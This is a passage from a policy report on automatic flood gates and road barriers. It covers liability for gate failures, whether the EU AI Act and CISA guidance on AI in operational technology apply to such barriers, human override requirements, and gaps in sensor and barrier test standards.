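| Retreat rule, local gates | 957 of 3,010 (32%) | 1,445 of 2,193 (66%) | 1,480 of 1,834 (81%) |

Part of the improvement comes from a fall in the number of gates that need a liability clause. The clause is needed only where someone other than the authority's own staff works the gate, and hundreds of gates moved to staff operation or disappeared. The 1,322 gates with a clause in 2025 were 76 percent of those that still needed one, but only 60 percent of the original 2,192 local gates.

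Progress has also slowed. Only 60 local gates gained a liability clause in the 14 months to August 2025, and at that pace covering the remaining 421 would take about eight years. One likely reason is that this part of the transport ministry's notice is technical advice for local authorities, so they don't have to follow it.

### What would the same rule look like for an automatic gate?

An officer who supervises an automatic gate needs to know when they will be blamed. Officers who expect punishment for every missed closure and none for a false one will never veto a closure. If they hear complaints only about traffic jams, they may veto too many. A written rule could make the authority liable for damage whenever the officer followed the procedure, and hold officers personally responsible only for gross negligence, such as switching off automatic closure before a storm without telling anyone.

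The authority would then need to recover its costs from whoever caused the fault. One possible division is:

| What went wrong | Who should answer | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The trigger level was too high or the sensor was in the wrong place | The authority that approved it | The signed design decision |
| The sensor was outside its stated accuracy | The manufacturer | A test of the sensor after the event |
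| The installer entered the wrong road height | The installer | The survey and the first water test |
| A known fault went unrepaired | The authority or its maintenance contractor | Fault messages and repair dates |
| The officer cancelled a justified closure | The authority, unless the officer was grossly negligent | The alarm, the camera picture and the time of the veto |

Victims should not have to work out from this table who is responsible. At Osong, dividing responsibility among a contractor, a supervision firm, a city, a province and several agencies has already taken more than three years. It would be fairer for the authority to pay victims first and argue with its suppliers about their shares afterwards.

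Such a rule depends on records, and some of Japan's gates lack them. River authorities must inspect each gate at least once a year and keep a record of the date, the inspector's name and the result for the moving parts. Of the 110 gates in the ministry's survey, six had no record for the moving parts, and one of those six did not close smoothly when officials tried it. In August 2025, 560 local gates still relied on people to close them and had no written criterion for when to do so. An automatic gate must have a criterion because its software needs a trigger level, and an investigator can later ask whoever chose that level to explain the choice.

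### Does the EU AI Act cover a flood barrier?

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act (2024) sets its strictest requirements for "high-risk" systems. These include AI used as a safety component in managing and operating critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. A safety component is a part that performs a safety function, or whose failure endangers people or property.

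A learned model that lowers a barrier across a flooded road probably falls under "road traffic" on the high-risk list. This is less certain for a rural crossing with little traffic, because the entry's heading is "critical infrastructure". The list does not include flood defences. It covers water supply, but that means delivering water to users, so a gate that keeps a river out of a town seems to fall outside the list unless it also protects a waterworks or closes a road. The same model could therefore be high-risk at a small road barrier but not at a floodgate that protects thousands of homes. Parts of a motorised gate may also come under EU machinery law, which has its own safety rules.

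A barrier that closes at 15 cm probably isn't an AI system. Under the Act, an AI system must infer from its inputs how to produce outputs such as predictions or decisions, and the Act's introduction excludes systems that only follow rules set by people. Calling the product AI, as Mapo-gu does with its barrier, doesn't change this. Forecasting systems are harder to classify. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines exclude some machine learning that only speeds up established physics-based models, so a model trained to copy a hydraulic simulation could be a borderline case.

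Article 14 covers human oversight. The people in charge of a high-risk system must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions
- stay aware that people tend to trust automatic output too much
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse it
- stop the system in a safe state

These rules do not require a person to approve each closure. Oversight must match the risk, the system's autonomy and the setting, and the Act requires confirmation by two people only for certain uses of biometric identification. A barrier that closes immediately and then reports the closure could therefore comply if a trained officer can see the evidence and raise the arm. The stop function needs more thought, because freezing the arm halfway or leaving it up during a storm does not put the road in a safe state.

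A town can also take on the manufacturer's duties without noticing. If it buys a model that only advises staff about flooding and then connects it to a barrier, the new purpose may make the system high-risk. The Act would then treat the town as the system's provider, responsible for risk management, documentation and testing. Providers must also report a death linked to the system within ten days of learning of it.

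The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. An amendment that took effect in July delayed them to 2 December 2027 for the systems on this list and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

### Advice from the cyber agencies

The United States has no equivalent law for barriers, but its cybersecurity agency, CISA, has published advice with partners in Australia, Britain, Germany and other countries. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) covers AI in the computers that run physical equipment such as pumps, valves and gates. The agencies advise against letting AI such as large language models make safety decisions in these settings. They want people to stay responsible for safety, with a human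 in the loop for critical decisions and a way to bypass the AI when it fails.

At an underpass that fills in three minutes, people could die if the barrier had to wait for human approval. This conflict between speed and human review mostly disappears if a simple water switch closes the road and the AI only adds early warnings, an arrangement ISO/IEC TR 5469 also allows. A county would find it harder to justify letting a learned model alone decide when to close the road. The agencies focus on machine learning but write that their advice can also apply to simpler automation, so a county with fixed-rule barriers could still use the sections on testing, fallback and network access. The advice isn't binding, but a lawyer could cite it to show what a careful operator would have done.

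### The standards that don't exist

A flood sensor is hard to call defective if nobody has agreed how well it should work. IEC 61508 describes how to build a reliable safety system, but not how much mud, heat or debris a street sensor has to survive. In Taiwan, Hsinchu County wants a common specification that local governments can use when they invite bids. Changhua County has also asked for one, telling the Control Yuan, Taiwan's government watchdog, that parts from different makers may not fit together, which makes repairs harder. Chiayi City wants national criteria for when to move or remove a sensor. In January 2025, the Control Yuan advised the Water Resources Agency to consider these requests.

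A barrier would need a stricter specification than a sensor that only reports, since Taiwan's availability rule allows hours of silence.

Tests for the barriers themselves are more developed but differ between countries. Lee, Kim and Park (2026), in *A review of Performance Evaluation Methods for Underground Flood Protection Equipment*, compared the American, British, Japanese and South Korean standards for equipment such as flood barriers and watertight doors. They found no unified global standard, and the national ones rely mostly on still water. Water running down a steep entrance can exceed 3 metres a second and carry debris. A rough calculation shows how much the speed matters for a barrier holding back one metre of water:

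- average pressure from still water = ½ × 1,000 × 9.8 × 1 = 4.9 kilopascals
- extra pressure where water at 3 metres a second is brought to a stop = ½ × 1,000 × 3² = 4.5 kilopascals

The moving water can nearly double the load on the barrier, even before any debris hits it. Lee, Kim and Park propose tests with fast surges, stricter grades for more important sites and proof that the equipment lasts. Their abstract does not mention testing the sensor and the barrier together. Until a standard covers a combined test, a county can require one in its purchase contract. For example, the supplier could have to raise real water at the sensor and show that the arm comes down at the agreed depth, within the agreed time and with the mains power off.
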